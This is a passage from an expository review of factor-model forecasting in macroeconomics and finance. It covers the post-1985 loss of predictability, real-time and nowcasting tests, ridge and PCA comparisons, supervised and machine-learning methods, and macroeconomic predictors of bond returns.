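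In absolute terms, the factor forecasts of annual growth in industrial production became more accurate, with mean squared error falling from about 19 to 14. The constant forecast's error fell much further, from 43 to 11, because there was less variation left to predict. Errors from the volatile 1970s also dominate any average over the whole period, so the factor model's error for industrial production from 1970 to 2003 was still 37 per cent below the constant forecast's, even though it was 22 per cent above it after 1985.

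Human forecasters also lost their advantage, so the loss of predictability was not specific to principal components. Between 1975 and 1984, the Greenbook's error for inflation four quarters ahead was 0.23 times that of a constant forecast, and the ratio for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll, was 0.32. Between 1985 and 1999, the ratios rose to 1.18 and 1.82. Professional forecasts of output did better in the later period, with a ratio of 0.74 at the same horizon, but with only 60 quarters of data this was not a statistically significant improvement over the constant forecast.

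To find the cause, D'Agostino and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression to three factors and each target, separately for each period. They then simulated economies that combined one period's coefficients with the other's shock variances. With the early coefficients and the smaller late shocks, the model's error for consumer prices was 0.49 times the constant forecast's, close to the early period's 0.42. With the late coefficients and the larger early shocks, the ratio was 0.90. Smaller shocks alone therefore could not explain the result, because the links between the series had also changed.

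In the discussion paper version, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico find that real activity, especially housing, stopped predicting inflation, and that the spread between long and short interest rates stopped predicting real activity. These predictors correspond closely to the two factors behind Stock and Watson's results. The single factor that improved their inflation forecasts mainly measured output and employment, and the second factor, which was needed to improve their industrial production forecasts, included interest rate spreads.

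### Other countries and common datasets

Results outside the United States have been more mixed. Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler surveyed published factor forecasts in 2008 and found that they generally beat small models, with larger gains for US than for UK variables. The gains for output were also larger in the United States than in the euro area, but the reverse was true for inflation. Christian Schumacher and Ard den Reijer found that a version of dynamic PCA forecast German and Dutch GDP better than ordinary PCA did.

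Differences between studies are hard to interpret when each uses its own panel. Stock and Watson's series came from a commercial database, and later authors updated or trimmed the list in different ways. McCracken and Ng's FRED-MD removed much of this variation for US data. It is free, the St. Louis Fed updates it every month, and it comes with a standard transformation for each series. The February 2026 editions of FRED-MD and its quarterly counterpart, FRED-QD, contain 127 and 248 series, according to *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026). That paper uses the diffusion index forecast as the benchmark for a newer method. For the euro area, *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) uses a new dataset, EA-MD-QD.

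The bank's archive also keeps earlier versions of the data, called vintages, so a researcher can give a model exactly the figures that were available in, say, March 2008. The first usable vintage for a broad panel is from August 1999.

### Real-time tests since 1999

Carriero and colleagues used these vintages to forecast 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024. They measured errors against the data published about six months after each target month and excluded targets from January to June 2020. Their factor model, which follows McCracken and Ng, adds up to eight factors chosen by Bai and Ng's criterion to an autoregression. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag. The table shows the squares of their ratios of root mean squared errors, so that they are comparable with the figures above.

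| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Housing series (median) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Price series (median) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 2.48 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| All 123 series (median) | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

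Factors still improved forecasts of the labour market and housing up to about six months ahead. For output and prices, the gain disappeared after a month or two, and at 12 months none of these targets showed a useful gain. The factor model forecast the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, very badly, probably because this rate often stays unchanged for months while a regression on several noisy factors keeps predicting small movements.

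The results at 12 months are not directly comparable with Stock and Watson's, because the targets differ. Stock and Watson forecast growth over the whole year, whereas Carriero and colleagues forecast growth in the single month a year ahead. Suppose monthly growth consists of a predictable part with variance 0.1, which is constant over the year, and independent noise with variance 1. Predicting the first part perfectly reduces the mean squared error for a single month by only 9 per cent. For average growth over the year, most of the noise cancels, and the reduction is 55 per cent. A small gain for single months can therefore correspond to a larger gain for annual growth, though ratios above 1 give no sign of any gain.

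Some of the 24 per cent gain for employment at one month could come from a weak benchmark, since a single lag may miss much of the series' persistence. D'Agostino and colleagues found no gain from factors for employment after 1985, even at three months, when the autoregression should capture most of that persistence. The periods also differ, since the later test includes the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

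The crisis may matter because forecasts that use more than a series' recent past are most useful when the economy changes direction. Carriero and colleagues tracked errors over time only for their own neural network model. Its advantage over the autoregression was largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, and it had little or no advantage during the expansions of the mid-2000s and 2016–19. If the same is true of factor models, their average performance depends heavily on how many recessions the test period contains.

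The simplest forecasts of inflation remain hard to beat. In *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a random walk, which predicts no change from the latest value, matched or beat seven more elaborate models at short and medium horizons, with both real-time and revised data.

### Nowcasting

Factor models are used steadily at a shorter horizon, for nowcasting. A nowcast estimates GDP growth in the current quarter from monthly series published before the official GDP estimate, which is quarterly and appears late. The first official US estimate for the third quarter of 2023, for example, was due on 26 October, nearly four weeks after the quarter ended.

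Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, set out a formal method for updating a GDP nowcast from a large panel whose series arrive on different dates. The factor model predicts every series before its release. The difference between the published figure and the prediction is the "news", which the model multiplies by a weight that reflects how informative the series is about GDP. For example, if the model expects industrial production to rise by 0.2 per cent but the published figure is a fall of 0.4 per cent, the news is −0.6 percentage points. With a weight of 0.3, the GDP nowcast falls by 0.18 percentage points. A release that matches the prediction leaves the nowcast unchanged.

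The weight also depends on when a series is released. Business surveys measure activity less directly than production data, but they come out earlier, when the model has little other data for the month. The working paper *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005) found that the Philadelphia Fed's surveys had a large effect on the nowcast.

The New York Fed began publishing a weekly nowcast of this kind in April 2016. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which uses 35 series. One factor affects all of them, and others affect only surveys, labour market data or prices. From 2017 to 2019, surveys accounted for about a fifth of the nowcast's movements, more than any other category.

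They measured the new model's accuracy by reconstructing the nowcasts it would have produced from the data available each week. The table gives mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, against the first official estimate of annualised GDP growth.

| Time before the GDP release | 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 2020 Q4 to 2023 Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| One month | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| One day | 1.3 | 7.7 |

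Before the pandemic, the typical error fell from 1.5 percentage points two months before the release to 1.1 on the day before it. The original model did about as well. After the pandemic, the typical error was 2.8 points on the day before the release. The worst miss was for the first quarter of 2022, when the final nowcast was 4.1 per cent and the first estimate was −1.4 per cent. A constant forecast of 2 per cent growth in all ten quarters would have had a mean squared error of 9.0, not much worse than the model's 7.7. Ten quarters are too few to show that the model has permanently lost its accuracy, but they provide little evidence that the model helped in this period.

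Forecasts from earlier years allow a rough comparison with surveys. In D'Agostino and colleagues' data for 1985 to 1999, mid-quarter forecasts of current-quarter output growth had a mean squared error of about 2.9 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and about 2.8 in the Greenbook. The New York Fed's model had an error of 3.2 against the third official estimate in 2006 to 2019, using forecasts made slightly later in the quarter, two months before the first GDP release. These figures suggest similar accuracy, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the model's period includes the financial crisis.

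The bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic had made its input data volatile. It resumed publication on 8 September 2023 with a model that allows volatility to change and includes a temporary pandemic factor. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, shows how the new model would have behaved in 2020. In early May, the April employment figures would have pushed the nowcast for second-quarter growth down to −143 per cent at an annual rate. The final nowcast would have been −36.6 per cent, fairly close to the first official estimate of −32.9 per cent. The model's 68 per cent probability interval was never more than about 6.5 points wide that quarter, so it greatly understated the uncertainty in May.

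The New York Fed was still publishing its nowcast in August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)*. Other regional Federal Reserve banks publish their own, and not all of them use a broad panel. The Cleveland Fed, for example, nowcasts inflation from a few series, including daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which describes these nowcasts, tests language models against the consensus of professional forecasters. For GDP, the consensus was already close to the official figure at the start of the nowcasting period, and none of the models materially improved on it. The test covers only the February and March 2026 releases, but it suggests that a nowcasting model should have to beat both the consensus and an autoregression.

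## Do other ways of using many predictors forecast better?

PCA chooses its components without using the series to be forecast. In the invented panel of 100 series and 100 dates from the discussion of selection rules, the target depended only on the weakest of three factors, so keeping the two largest components did not help forecast it. According to *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, ignoring the target could explain why principal components sometimes forecast worse than Bayesian regression and averages of many small forecasts, which both compress the panel in a way that depends on the target.

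### Shrinking components instead of dropping them

Ridge regression keeps all N series but penalises large coefficients. It picks the coefficients b₁, …, b_N that minimise

(sum of squared residuals) + ν(b₁² + … + b_N²).

A larger ν pulls the coefficients closer to zero. In Bayesian terms, they are the most probable coefficients if the forecaster's prior for each is a normal distribution with mean zero.

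De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, show that ridge and PCA forecasts are weighted sums of the same terms. Both regress the target on each principal component, multiply the fitted contribution of component j by a weight wⱼ, and add up the results. PCA gives a weight of 1 to the components it keeps and 0 to the rest, which is a hard threshold. Ridge applies a soft one,

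wⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + ν/T),

where μⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of X′X/T. The table shows the weights in the invented panel.

| Component | Eigenvalue | PCA, two kept | Ridge, ν/T = 4 | Ridge, ν/T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | 32.0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Second factor | 12.1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Third factor | 4.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Largest noise component | 3.8 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Noise component of average size | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

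With the smaller penalty, ridge keeps more than half of the third factor's contribution and nearly half of the largest noise component's contribution. The weights of all 97 noise components add up to about 17.

Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* that if PCA keeps exactly the components whose eigenvalues exceed ν/T, its expected error in fitting the conditional mean is at most four times that of ridge. Above that cut-off, ridge gives each component a weight of at least 1/2, so its estimation variance is at least a quarter of PCA's. Below the cut-off, ridge removes more than half of each component's contribution, so its squared bias is more than a quarter of PCA's.

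Random projections give a similar result. The forecaster forms k averages of the N series with random weights and regresses the target on them, repeats this many times with new weights, and then averages the forecasts. The components with large eigenvalues dominate most of the random averages, so they have the most influence on the final forecast.

### Convergence with weaker factors

*Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (Boot and Keijsers, 2025) compares how fast the three forecasts approach the conditional mean when the factors have strength α. With a penalty of ν = NT/k, ridge shrinks the factors' contributions by a share of order N^(1−α)/k and gives the noise components weights of order k/min(N, T). Weaker factors therefore require a larger k, which increases the weight on noise. PCA with the right number of factors avoids this trade-off.

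All three forecasts are consistent under the same conditions on factor strength. The proof requires α above 1/3 if N and T grow in proportion, and α above 1 − 2g/3 if T grows only like N^g, with g below 1. But the forecasts' guaranteed convergence rates differ. In the next table, an entry of 0.25 means the error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−0.25). Random projections have the same rates as ridge.

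| α | PCA, T proportional to N | Ridge, T proportional to N | PCA, T like N^0.75 | Ridge, T like N^0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.5 and T proportional to N, halving the error bound requires 16 times as many series and dates for PCA, but 256 times as many for ridge. If the idiosyncratic terms are independent over time, this difference disappears, and ridge's bound shrinks more slowly than PCA's only when the factors are weak and N grows faster than T.

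With strong factors, the methods converge equally fast. De Mol and colleagues had earlier proved only that the ridge error shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/4) at best. Their 2024 paper, *The asymptotic equivalence of ridge and principal component regression with many predictors*, also establishes a common rate under an approximate factor structure.

### Ridge and PCA on US data

De Mol and colleagues compared the methods on 131 monthly US series, forecasting 12 months ahead from rolling ten-year windows. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a random walk, which for industrial production includes a constant growth rate. The ridge results use the penalty at which the regression explained half of the target's variance in the first window.

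| Target | Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | PCA, 10 components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| Industrial production | Ridge | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Consumer price inflation | PCA, 3 components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Consumer price inflation | Ridge | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |

For industrial production, the ridge forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those from ten principal components, so the two methods mostly used the same information. The ridge forecasts varied much less, with 0.39 times the variance of actual growth, compared with 0.97 for PCA. This lower variance reduced their accuracy before 1985, when the panel predicted well, but reduced their errors afterwards, when it predicted less well.

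Boot and Keijsers ran a broader test on the January 2024 edition of FRED-MD. They forecast each of 127 variables from its own recent lags and a compressed version of the other series. They chose the number of factors, the ridge penalty and the number of projections by past forecasting performance, and scored the forecasts from 1980 to 2023. With windows of about 150 months, where gamma is 0.86, PCA had the smaller error for about 10 per cent of the variables. With windows of about 43 months, where gamma is 3, it did so for nearly 40 per cent.

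They also compared monthly with quarterly data over the same ten-year windows, for 102 variables available at both frequencies. Quarterly data leave 40 observations instead of 120. PCA beat ridge for 12.7 per cent of the variables with monthly data and 19.6 per cent with quarterly data. Against random projections, the shares were 5.9 and 18.6 per cent.

The results change with gamma in the direction the theory predicts, but PCA forecast better for fewer than half the variables at every window length. The convergence rates, which alone would suggest that PCA should do at least as well as ridge, describe how quickly errors shrink as the panel grows. Ridge can have the smaller error in a panel of 127 series even if its error shrinks more slowly.

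Persistent idiosyncratic terms are one likely reason other methods can forecast better than PCA. Boot and Keijsers simulated panels of 100 to 500 series with two factors. When the idiosyncratic terms were independent over time, PCA was the most accurate method at every factor strength they tried. When each term retained 0.7 of its value from one period to the next, PCA became much less accurate in small panels with weak factors, while ridge hardly changed. Persistence enlarges the leading noise eigenvalues, so a noise component can rank above the second factor, and PCA with two components then drops that factor. Keeping more components recovered most of the lost accuracy, but ridge and random projections were still more accurate in small samples.

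The factor model also assumes that the idiosyncratic terms do not help predict the target, which may be false. If building permits help predict housing starts even after accounting for the business cycle, ridge can use that information, whereas PCA discards most of it. Boot and Keijsers cite a 2023 proof by Yi He that ridge is optimal when the idiosyncratic terms have many small random effects on the target.

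The shares include every win, however small. For one measure of industrial production, the statistic from the test of equal accuracy was 1.30 with the longest window, in favour of ridge, and −1.40 with the shortest, in favour of PCA. Neither value is significant at the 5 per cent level.

### When extra series do harm

A forecaster can also change the panel instead of the method. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, simulated a target that depends on the second of two factors. With 20 series that respond only to that factor, a forecast from one component had a squared error of 0.28, relative to the size of the conditional mean. Adding 40 series that respond wholly or mainly to the other factor raised the error to 1.07. Using two components with all 60 series gave an error of 0.30, so almost all the increase came from keeping too few components for the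 larger panel.

Correlated idiosyncratic terms, like those of the near-duplicate price series discussed earlier, are a second source of harm. Boivin and Ng found that 115 of the 147 US series in a panel had idiosyncratic terms with a correlation above 0.5 with those of at least one other series. So they dropped the series whose residuals were most or second most correlated with those of another series, which left 33. The table gives 12-month forecast errors for 1971 to 1997 relative to those of an autoregression, averaged over the four real variables and four price indexes that Stock and Watson forecast in 2002.

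| Panel | Series | Real variables | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Reduced, residuals from six factors | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Reduced, residuals from three factors | 33 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Reduced, six factors, past data only | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

The smaller panel of 33 series slightly improves the forecasts of real variables with residuals from six factors, but makes them much worse with residuals from three. The second and third rows also use residual correlations from the whole sample, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. With only past data, the gain for real variables nearly disappears and the price forecasts get worse.

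The last row shows a larger gain for real variables. Lags of the target already measure recent activity, so a panel without output and employment series loses little and gives more prominence to interest rate spreads. But this panel was one of ten alternatives that Boivin and Ng tried, and most of the test period came before the spreads' predictive power declined.

### Using the target to find the factors

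Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, a working paper published in 2008, let the target decide which series enter the panel. Their simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Regress the target on its own lags and one candidate series, and record the t-statistic of that series. Repeat for every series.
2. Keep the series whose t-statistics exceed a threshold in absolute value.
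3. Extract principal components from these series only.
4. Choose among the components by BIC and forecast as usual.

Step 1 evaluates each series separately, so the selected series may all measure much the same thing. A second version therefore ranks the series jointly, using the lasso or a related method. The lasso replaces the squared coefficients in the ridge penalty with their absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

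Bai and Ng tested the approach on forecasts of US inflation, which are harder to improve with factors than forecasts of output. Targeting reduced forecast errors at every horizon, and adding the squares of the series to the panel often reduced them further. Housing starts and interest rates were useful at all horizons, but the full list of selected series changed with the horizon and the sample period.

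*The Three-Pass Regression Filter* (Kelly and Pruitt, 2011) presents a method that weights the series instead of selecting them. The method needs one or more proxies, which are observed variables that depend on the factors relevant to the target. The target itself can serve as the proxy.

1. For each series, regress its values over time on the proxy and keep the slope.
2. For each date, regress the N values of the series on their N slopes. The coefficient is the estimated factor for that date.
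3. Regress the target on the estimated factor and forecast.

A series unrelated to the target gets a slope near zero and has little influence in the second pass. Kelly and Pruitt prove that the forecast converges to the best one possible as N and T grow, even if irrelevant factors dominate the panel. The forecaster needs to specify only the number of relevant factors. On US macroeconomic data, the filter forecast key variables significantly better than autoregressions did.

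Convergence can be slow when the relevant factor is small. In the invented panel, the target has a coefficient of 0.5 on the weakest factor, whose summed squared loadings are 2.5. In the second pass, that factor gets a weight proportional to 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The strongest factor is unrelated to the target, but over 100 dates the sample covariance between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.1. This factor's summed squared loadings are 30, so its weight has a standard deviation of about 3 on the same scale. The filter's first factor would therefore usually contain more of the irrelevant factor than of the relevant one. Using the forecast errors as a second proxy, and then a third, would reduce the problem but require estimating more coefficients.

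Scaled PCA, which Dashan Huang and coauthors published in 2022, is simpler. It regresses the target on each standardised series separately, multiplies the series by its slope, and applies ordinary PCA to the rescaled panel. Then series that predict the target have larger variances, so PCA gives them more weight. Huang and coauthors found that it generally forecast macroeconomic variables better than PCA.

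Stefano Giglio, Dacheng Xiu and Dake Zhang designed their supervised PCA for weak factors. It selects the series most correlated with the target, extracts one component from them, removes that component's effect from the target and every series in the panel, and then repeats the process. A factor that moves only 15 of 120 series is weak in the full panel but strong among those 15. Removing each component lets the next round find a factor of a different strength that the earlier one would otherwise obscure. They found empirically that weak factors helped predict inflation, industrial production and unemployment. The method helps less when every series responds only slightly to a factor, because the factor is then weak in every subset.

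### Factors made of hindsight

Using the target twice, once to build the factor and once to estimate its coefficient, makes overfitting easier. Suppose that N series and the target are all independent noise, and that a forecaster weights each series by its sample covariance with the target, as the three-pass filter in effect does. The factor is then proportional to XX′y/N, where y is the list of target values. The eigenvalues of XX′/N have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + T/N, so the factor explains a share of the target's variance close to

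1/(1 + T/N) = γ/(1 + γ).

With 130 series and 120 months, that share is 52 per cent. The factor explains none of the target's variance in new data, and using it raises the mean squared forecast error by γ/(1 + γ)², or 25 per cent. The first principal component of the same panel would typically explain about 1 per cent of the target's variance in the sample and raise the mean squared forecast error by less than 1 per cent.

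Selecting predictors by t-statistics has the same weakness. At the 5 per cent level, an average of six or seven out of 130 useless series would pass the test because they happened to correlate with past values of the target.

When the target depends on a strong factor, the true covariances eventually outweigh the accidental ones, so Kelly and Pruitt can prove consistency. Accidental covariances are most dangerous when the target is hard to predict and the sample is short, as with inflation after 1985. A fair test therefore has to repeat the selection or weighting at every forecast date, using only the data available then.

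### A few predictors or many?

Instead of using factors, a forecaster might look for a few good predictors. Such a model is called sparse, while a model with many small coefficients is called dense. De Mol and colleagues found that lasso forecasts with between 5 and 25 predictors were about as accurate as PCA forecasts and highly correlated with them. But the selected series changed over time and were often not ones an economist would have picked.

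We should expect this when predictors are highly correlated. Suppose that two standardised series have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and sample correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the target. The lasso keeps only the first series over a wide range of penalties. With 120 independent observations, the difference of 0.02 between the sample correlations has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lasso could easily have kept only the second series in a slightly different sample. The forecasts would be nearly the same, but the economic interpretation would change.

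In a 2021 paper subtitled "The Illusion of Sparsity", Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri used a prior that gives each predictor some probability of having a non-zero coefficient, with a separate parameter for how much the non-zero coefficients shrink. They estimated both the probability and the shrinkage from the data, so the model could end up sparse, dense or in between. In applications from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, the posterior probability was usually spread over many models, often with many predictors each, rather than concentrated on one small set of predictors.

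Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied in 2021 that the estimated degree of sparsity depends on the distribution assumed for the non-zero coefficients. A prior with heavier tails than the normal, for example, penalises a few large coefficients less and can lead to a sparser model. This weakens the evidence that the true model is dense, but it does not make it any clearer which few predictors are important.

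Simulations in *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods* suggest that whether penalised regressions or factor models forecast better depends on the data. Penalised regressions such as the lasso did very well when at least some coefficients were truly zero. Factor models were slightly better when the series had an approximate factor structure with little dependence among the idiosyncratic terms. A forecaster can also combine the two by extracting the factors first and applying the lasso to the residuals. This reduces the correlation between the candidate predictors and can pick up the series-specific information that PCA leaves out.

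### Machine learning

All the methods so far are linear, except that Bai and Ng include squared series in their panel. In a linear model, a fall in the factor from 0 to −1 changes the forecast by as much as a fall from −3 to −4. Credit conditions may matter little in normal times and a great deal in a crisis, and a linear model cannot represent this.

Kutateladze (2021), in *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling*, makes PCA non-linear. Kernel PCA replaces the sums of products in the T × T matrix XX′ with another measure of similarity between dates, such as one that falls exponentially with the squared distance between their predictor values. The leading eigenvectors of the new matrix are the factors in an ordinary forecasting regression. Kutateladze reports substantial gains over standard methods on a classic macroeconomic dataset. Jat and Padha (2024), in *Kernel Three Pass Regression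 Filter*, combine the kernel approach with Kelly and Pruitt's use of the forecast target.

Comparisons with other machine-learning methods have given mixed results. Kutateladze cites a 2018 study by Hyun Hak Kim and Norman Swanson in which models with factors nearly always beat a wide range of machine-learning methods. Marcelo Medeiros and coauthors found in 2021 that random forests gave the best forecasts of US inflation. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by rules such as "unemployment above 6 per cent" and predicts the average outcome of the group the new month falls into. A random forest therefore cannot forecast outside the range of outcomes in its training data, which is a drawback in a month as extreme as April 2020.

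In 2022, Philippe Goulet Coulombe and coauthors helped to explain the disagreement by varying one feature of the models at a time. Non-linearity brought the largest gains, mainly in periods of high uncertainty and financial stress. The neural network in Carriero and colleagues' real-time test also had its largest advantage around recessions. Goulet Coulombe and coauthors found no better way to compress a large panel than the standard factor model. Their results favour using principal components as inputs to a non-linear forecasting equation rather than replacing them.

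Developers train pretrained time-series models on large collections of series from many fields, so a user can forecast a new series without estimating anything. But the training data for a model trained in 2024 may already include the outcomes used in a historical test. The training collection for Salesforce's Moirai includes a version of FRED-MD, so evaluating Moirai on US data from the 1990s or 2000s does not test true forecasting. The developers of Amazon's Chronos kept FRED-MD out of its training data, but other series from the same years can still reveal when recessions happened. A stricter test uses only data published after training ended, which leaves few months to score and often no recession.

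## How well do factor models forecast asset returns and risk?

When investors can predict an unusually high return on an asset, their buying raises its price until much of the predictable gain is gone. The rest should mostly be a risk premium, the extra average return that investors demand for holding a risky asset. If they demand more in recessions, factors that track the business cycle should predict returns. Trading does not remove predictable patterns in risk in the same way, so a factor model may forecast risk better than returns.

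### Macroeconomic factors and bond returns

The excess return on a five-year government bond is the return from holding it for a year minus the one-year interest rate at the start of that year. By the end of the year, it is a four-year bond. Suppose the five-year yield is 4 per cent and the one-year rate is 3 per cent. If four-year bonds yield 4 per cent next year, the excess return is 5 × 4 − 4 × 4 − 3 = 1 per cent. If they yield 4.5 per cent, it is −1 per cent. Under the expectations hypothesis, the expected excess return never changes, so nothing should predict the excess return. John Cochrane and Monika Piazzesi found in 2005 that one combination of forward rates (the interest rates on future loans implied by current bond prices) predicted it well.

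Ludvigson and Ng (2009), in *Macro Factors in Bond Risk Premia*, asked whether macroeconomic factors add to this. They extracted eight principal components from 132 monthly US series for 1964 to 2003 and used BIC to choose among them and their powers. The table shows how much of the variance in next year's excess return each regression explains, adjusted for the number of predictors. The last column gives the mean squared error of forecasts from the macroeconomic factors for 1985 to 2003, relative to that of a constant forecast.

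| Bond | Forward rates | Macro factors | Both | Relative forecast error, macro factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 31% | 26% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 34% | 24% | 44% | 0.84 |
| 4 years | 37% | 23% | 45% | 0.87 |
| 5 years | 34% | 21% | 42% | 0.91 |

The first component, which mainly reflects employment and production, was the most important predictor. When economic activity was weak, the regression predicted high excess returns, as it should if investors want more compensation for risk in recessions. A component related to interest rate spreads also predicted returns, but it added nothing once the regression included forward rates.

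The test in the last column is less strict than it looks. Ludvigson and Ng re-estimated the factors and coefficients each month from past observations, but they had used the whole sample to choose which factors to include, and their data were revised.

### What the yield curve should already contain

The improvement from adding macroeconomic factors to forward rates is puzzling, because in standard models bond yields already reflect everything investors know about future interest rates and risk premia. If three variables drive all yields, an analyst can generally infer the three variables from three yields. Under this view, called the spanning hypothesis, the economy can affect bond returns, but employment data do not improve a forecast that already uses the yield curve.

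An exception is possible if two effects cancel. Suppose that bad economic news lowers the expected average short-term rate over five years by half a percentage point and raises the risk premium in the five-year yield by the same amount. The yield stays the same, but the expected excess return rises. Gregory Duffee showed in 2008 that a model can produce a factor hidden from yields in this way, and found evidence of one related to economic activity.

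In *Robust Bond Risk Premia* (2017, published 2018), Bauer and Hamilton argue that the usual tests reject the spanning hypothesis too easily. Yields fall in months when bond returns are unexpectedly high, so the yield-curve predictors are correlated with past forecast errors. These predictors are also very persistent. When the added macroeconomic predictors are persistent too, the two sets can appear related in a short sample even if they are not, as unrelated random walks can. The estimated coefficients on the added predictors remain unbiased, but their standard errors are too small, and the overlap between neighbouring annual returns makes this worse.

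Their remedy is a bootstrap in which the spanning hypothesis is true:

1. Fit a vector autoregression to the first three principal components of yields, and use it to generate artificial yields and bond returns.
2. Fit a separate vector autoregression to the macroeconomic factors, and generate artificial factors that cannot help to predict those returns.
3. Run the forecasting regression on the artificial data, and repeat to see how often the test finds predictive power that does not exist.

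They applied it to Ludvigson and Ng's follow-up study, *A Factor Analysis of Bond Risk Premia* (2009), which had concluded that the predictive power of real activity survived finite-sample checks. The joint test of eight macroeconomic factors rejected a true spanning hypothesis 32 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Adding the factors had raised the share of variance explained by 10 percentage points, which is within the range that factors with no predictive power could produce.

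This weakens the evidence but does not overturn it. With the bootstrap's stricter critical value, the joint test still rejects the null in the original sample, but not in data for 1985 to 2016. When Bauer and Hamilton forecast returns for 2009 to 2016, after the original study, the macroeconomic factors reduced the mean squared error by 22 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Eight years contain only about eight non-overlapping annual returns, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of this size. Three other sets of proposed predictors raised the error by 21 to 221 per cent.

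### Did investors have the data?

Data revisions made little difference to the forecasts of output and inflation that Bernanke and Boivin studied, but they matter more for forecasts of bond returns. *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2012; published 2018) compared revised and first-release versions of 68 macroeconomic series from 1982 onwards. Yield spreads alone explained 18 per cent of the variance of two-year bond returns. Adding the first principal component of the revised data raised this to 26 per cent, while adding that of the first-release data raised it only to 21 per cent. For five-year bonds, the corresponding figures were 19, 24 and 21 per cent.

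They then split the revised factor into the data available at the time, the effect of publication delays, and later revisions. The revisions were the strongest predictor. Even those made more than a year after the first release predicted returns over the coming year, although they came too late for investors to trade on them or for bond prices to reflect them during that year. The revisions were partly predictable, with the help of survey forecasts, but most of their power to predict returns came from the unpredictable part. In the published version, Ghysels and colleagues add that real-time data also weaken the tendency of estimated premia to rise in recessions. Their real-time forecasts still predicted returns, less strongly but to a statistically significant degree.

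Later studies disagree about how much predictive power remains, partly over which real-time data to use. Ghysels and colleagues used first releases, but an investor in June also knows any revisions to earlier months' figures published by then. Alberto Caruso and Laura Coroneo found in 2023 that interest rate forecasts based on the latest available vintage were nearly as accurate as those based on fully revised data. *Are bond returns predictable with real time macro data* (2023) uses the forecast target to extract factors and finds significant predictive power that the yield curve does not span.

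The choice of method can also introduce errors. Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) revised their neural network forecasts of bond returns in *Corrigendum* because the originals used information from after the forecast date. The corrected forecasts were less accurate but still significantly better than the benchmark. Studies also disagree about when returns are predictable. The 2023 study finds more predictability in recessions, whereas *Predicting Bond Return Predictability* (Thyrsgaard, 2022) finds it when economic activity is high and uncertainty is low.

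Soccorsi and Tsakou (2025), in *Macroeconomic cycles and bond return predictability*, use a harder test, with real-time data and non-overlapping monthly returns. Ordinary PCA uses the total covariance matrix, which combines short and long cycles. Soccorsi and Tsakou instead split this matrix by cycle length and extract components from one part at a time. Before doing so, they keep only the movements in each series that are related to bond returns and either inflation or the spread between long and short interest rates.

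Components from the whole matrix predicted poorly. The best forecasts combined an inflation factor from cycles of at least eight years with an interest-spread factor from cycles of one to three years. Between 1982 and 2020, these forecasts beat a constant forecast for every maturity from two to ten years and would have benefited investors with different attitudes to risk. This is encouraging, but the two factors were the best of 25 pairs compared over the same period, so some of their advantage may be luck. The period also contains few complete cycles of eight years or more.

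Better estimates of the factors also appear to improve forecasts. The estimator in *Estimation of Weak Factor Models* (Uematsu and Yamagata, 2019) shrinks small loadings to zero, and it forecast bond yields significantly better than principal components at every maturity tested. The method in *Feasible Weighted Projected Principal Component Analysis for Factor Models* (Choi, 2022) keeps only the movements in the panel related to four observed variables and gives less weight to noisy or mutually correlated series. It reduced forecast errors by about 6 to 17 per cent relative to ordinary PCA. One of the four variables is the forward-rate factor, so part of the gain may come from the yield curve.

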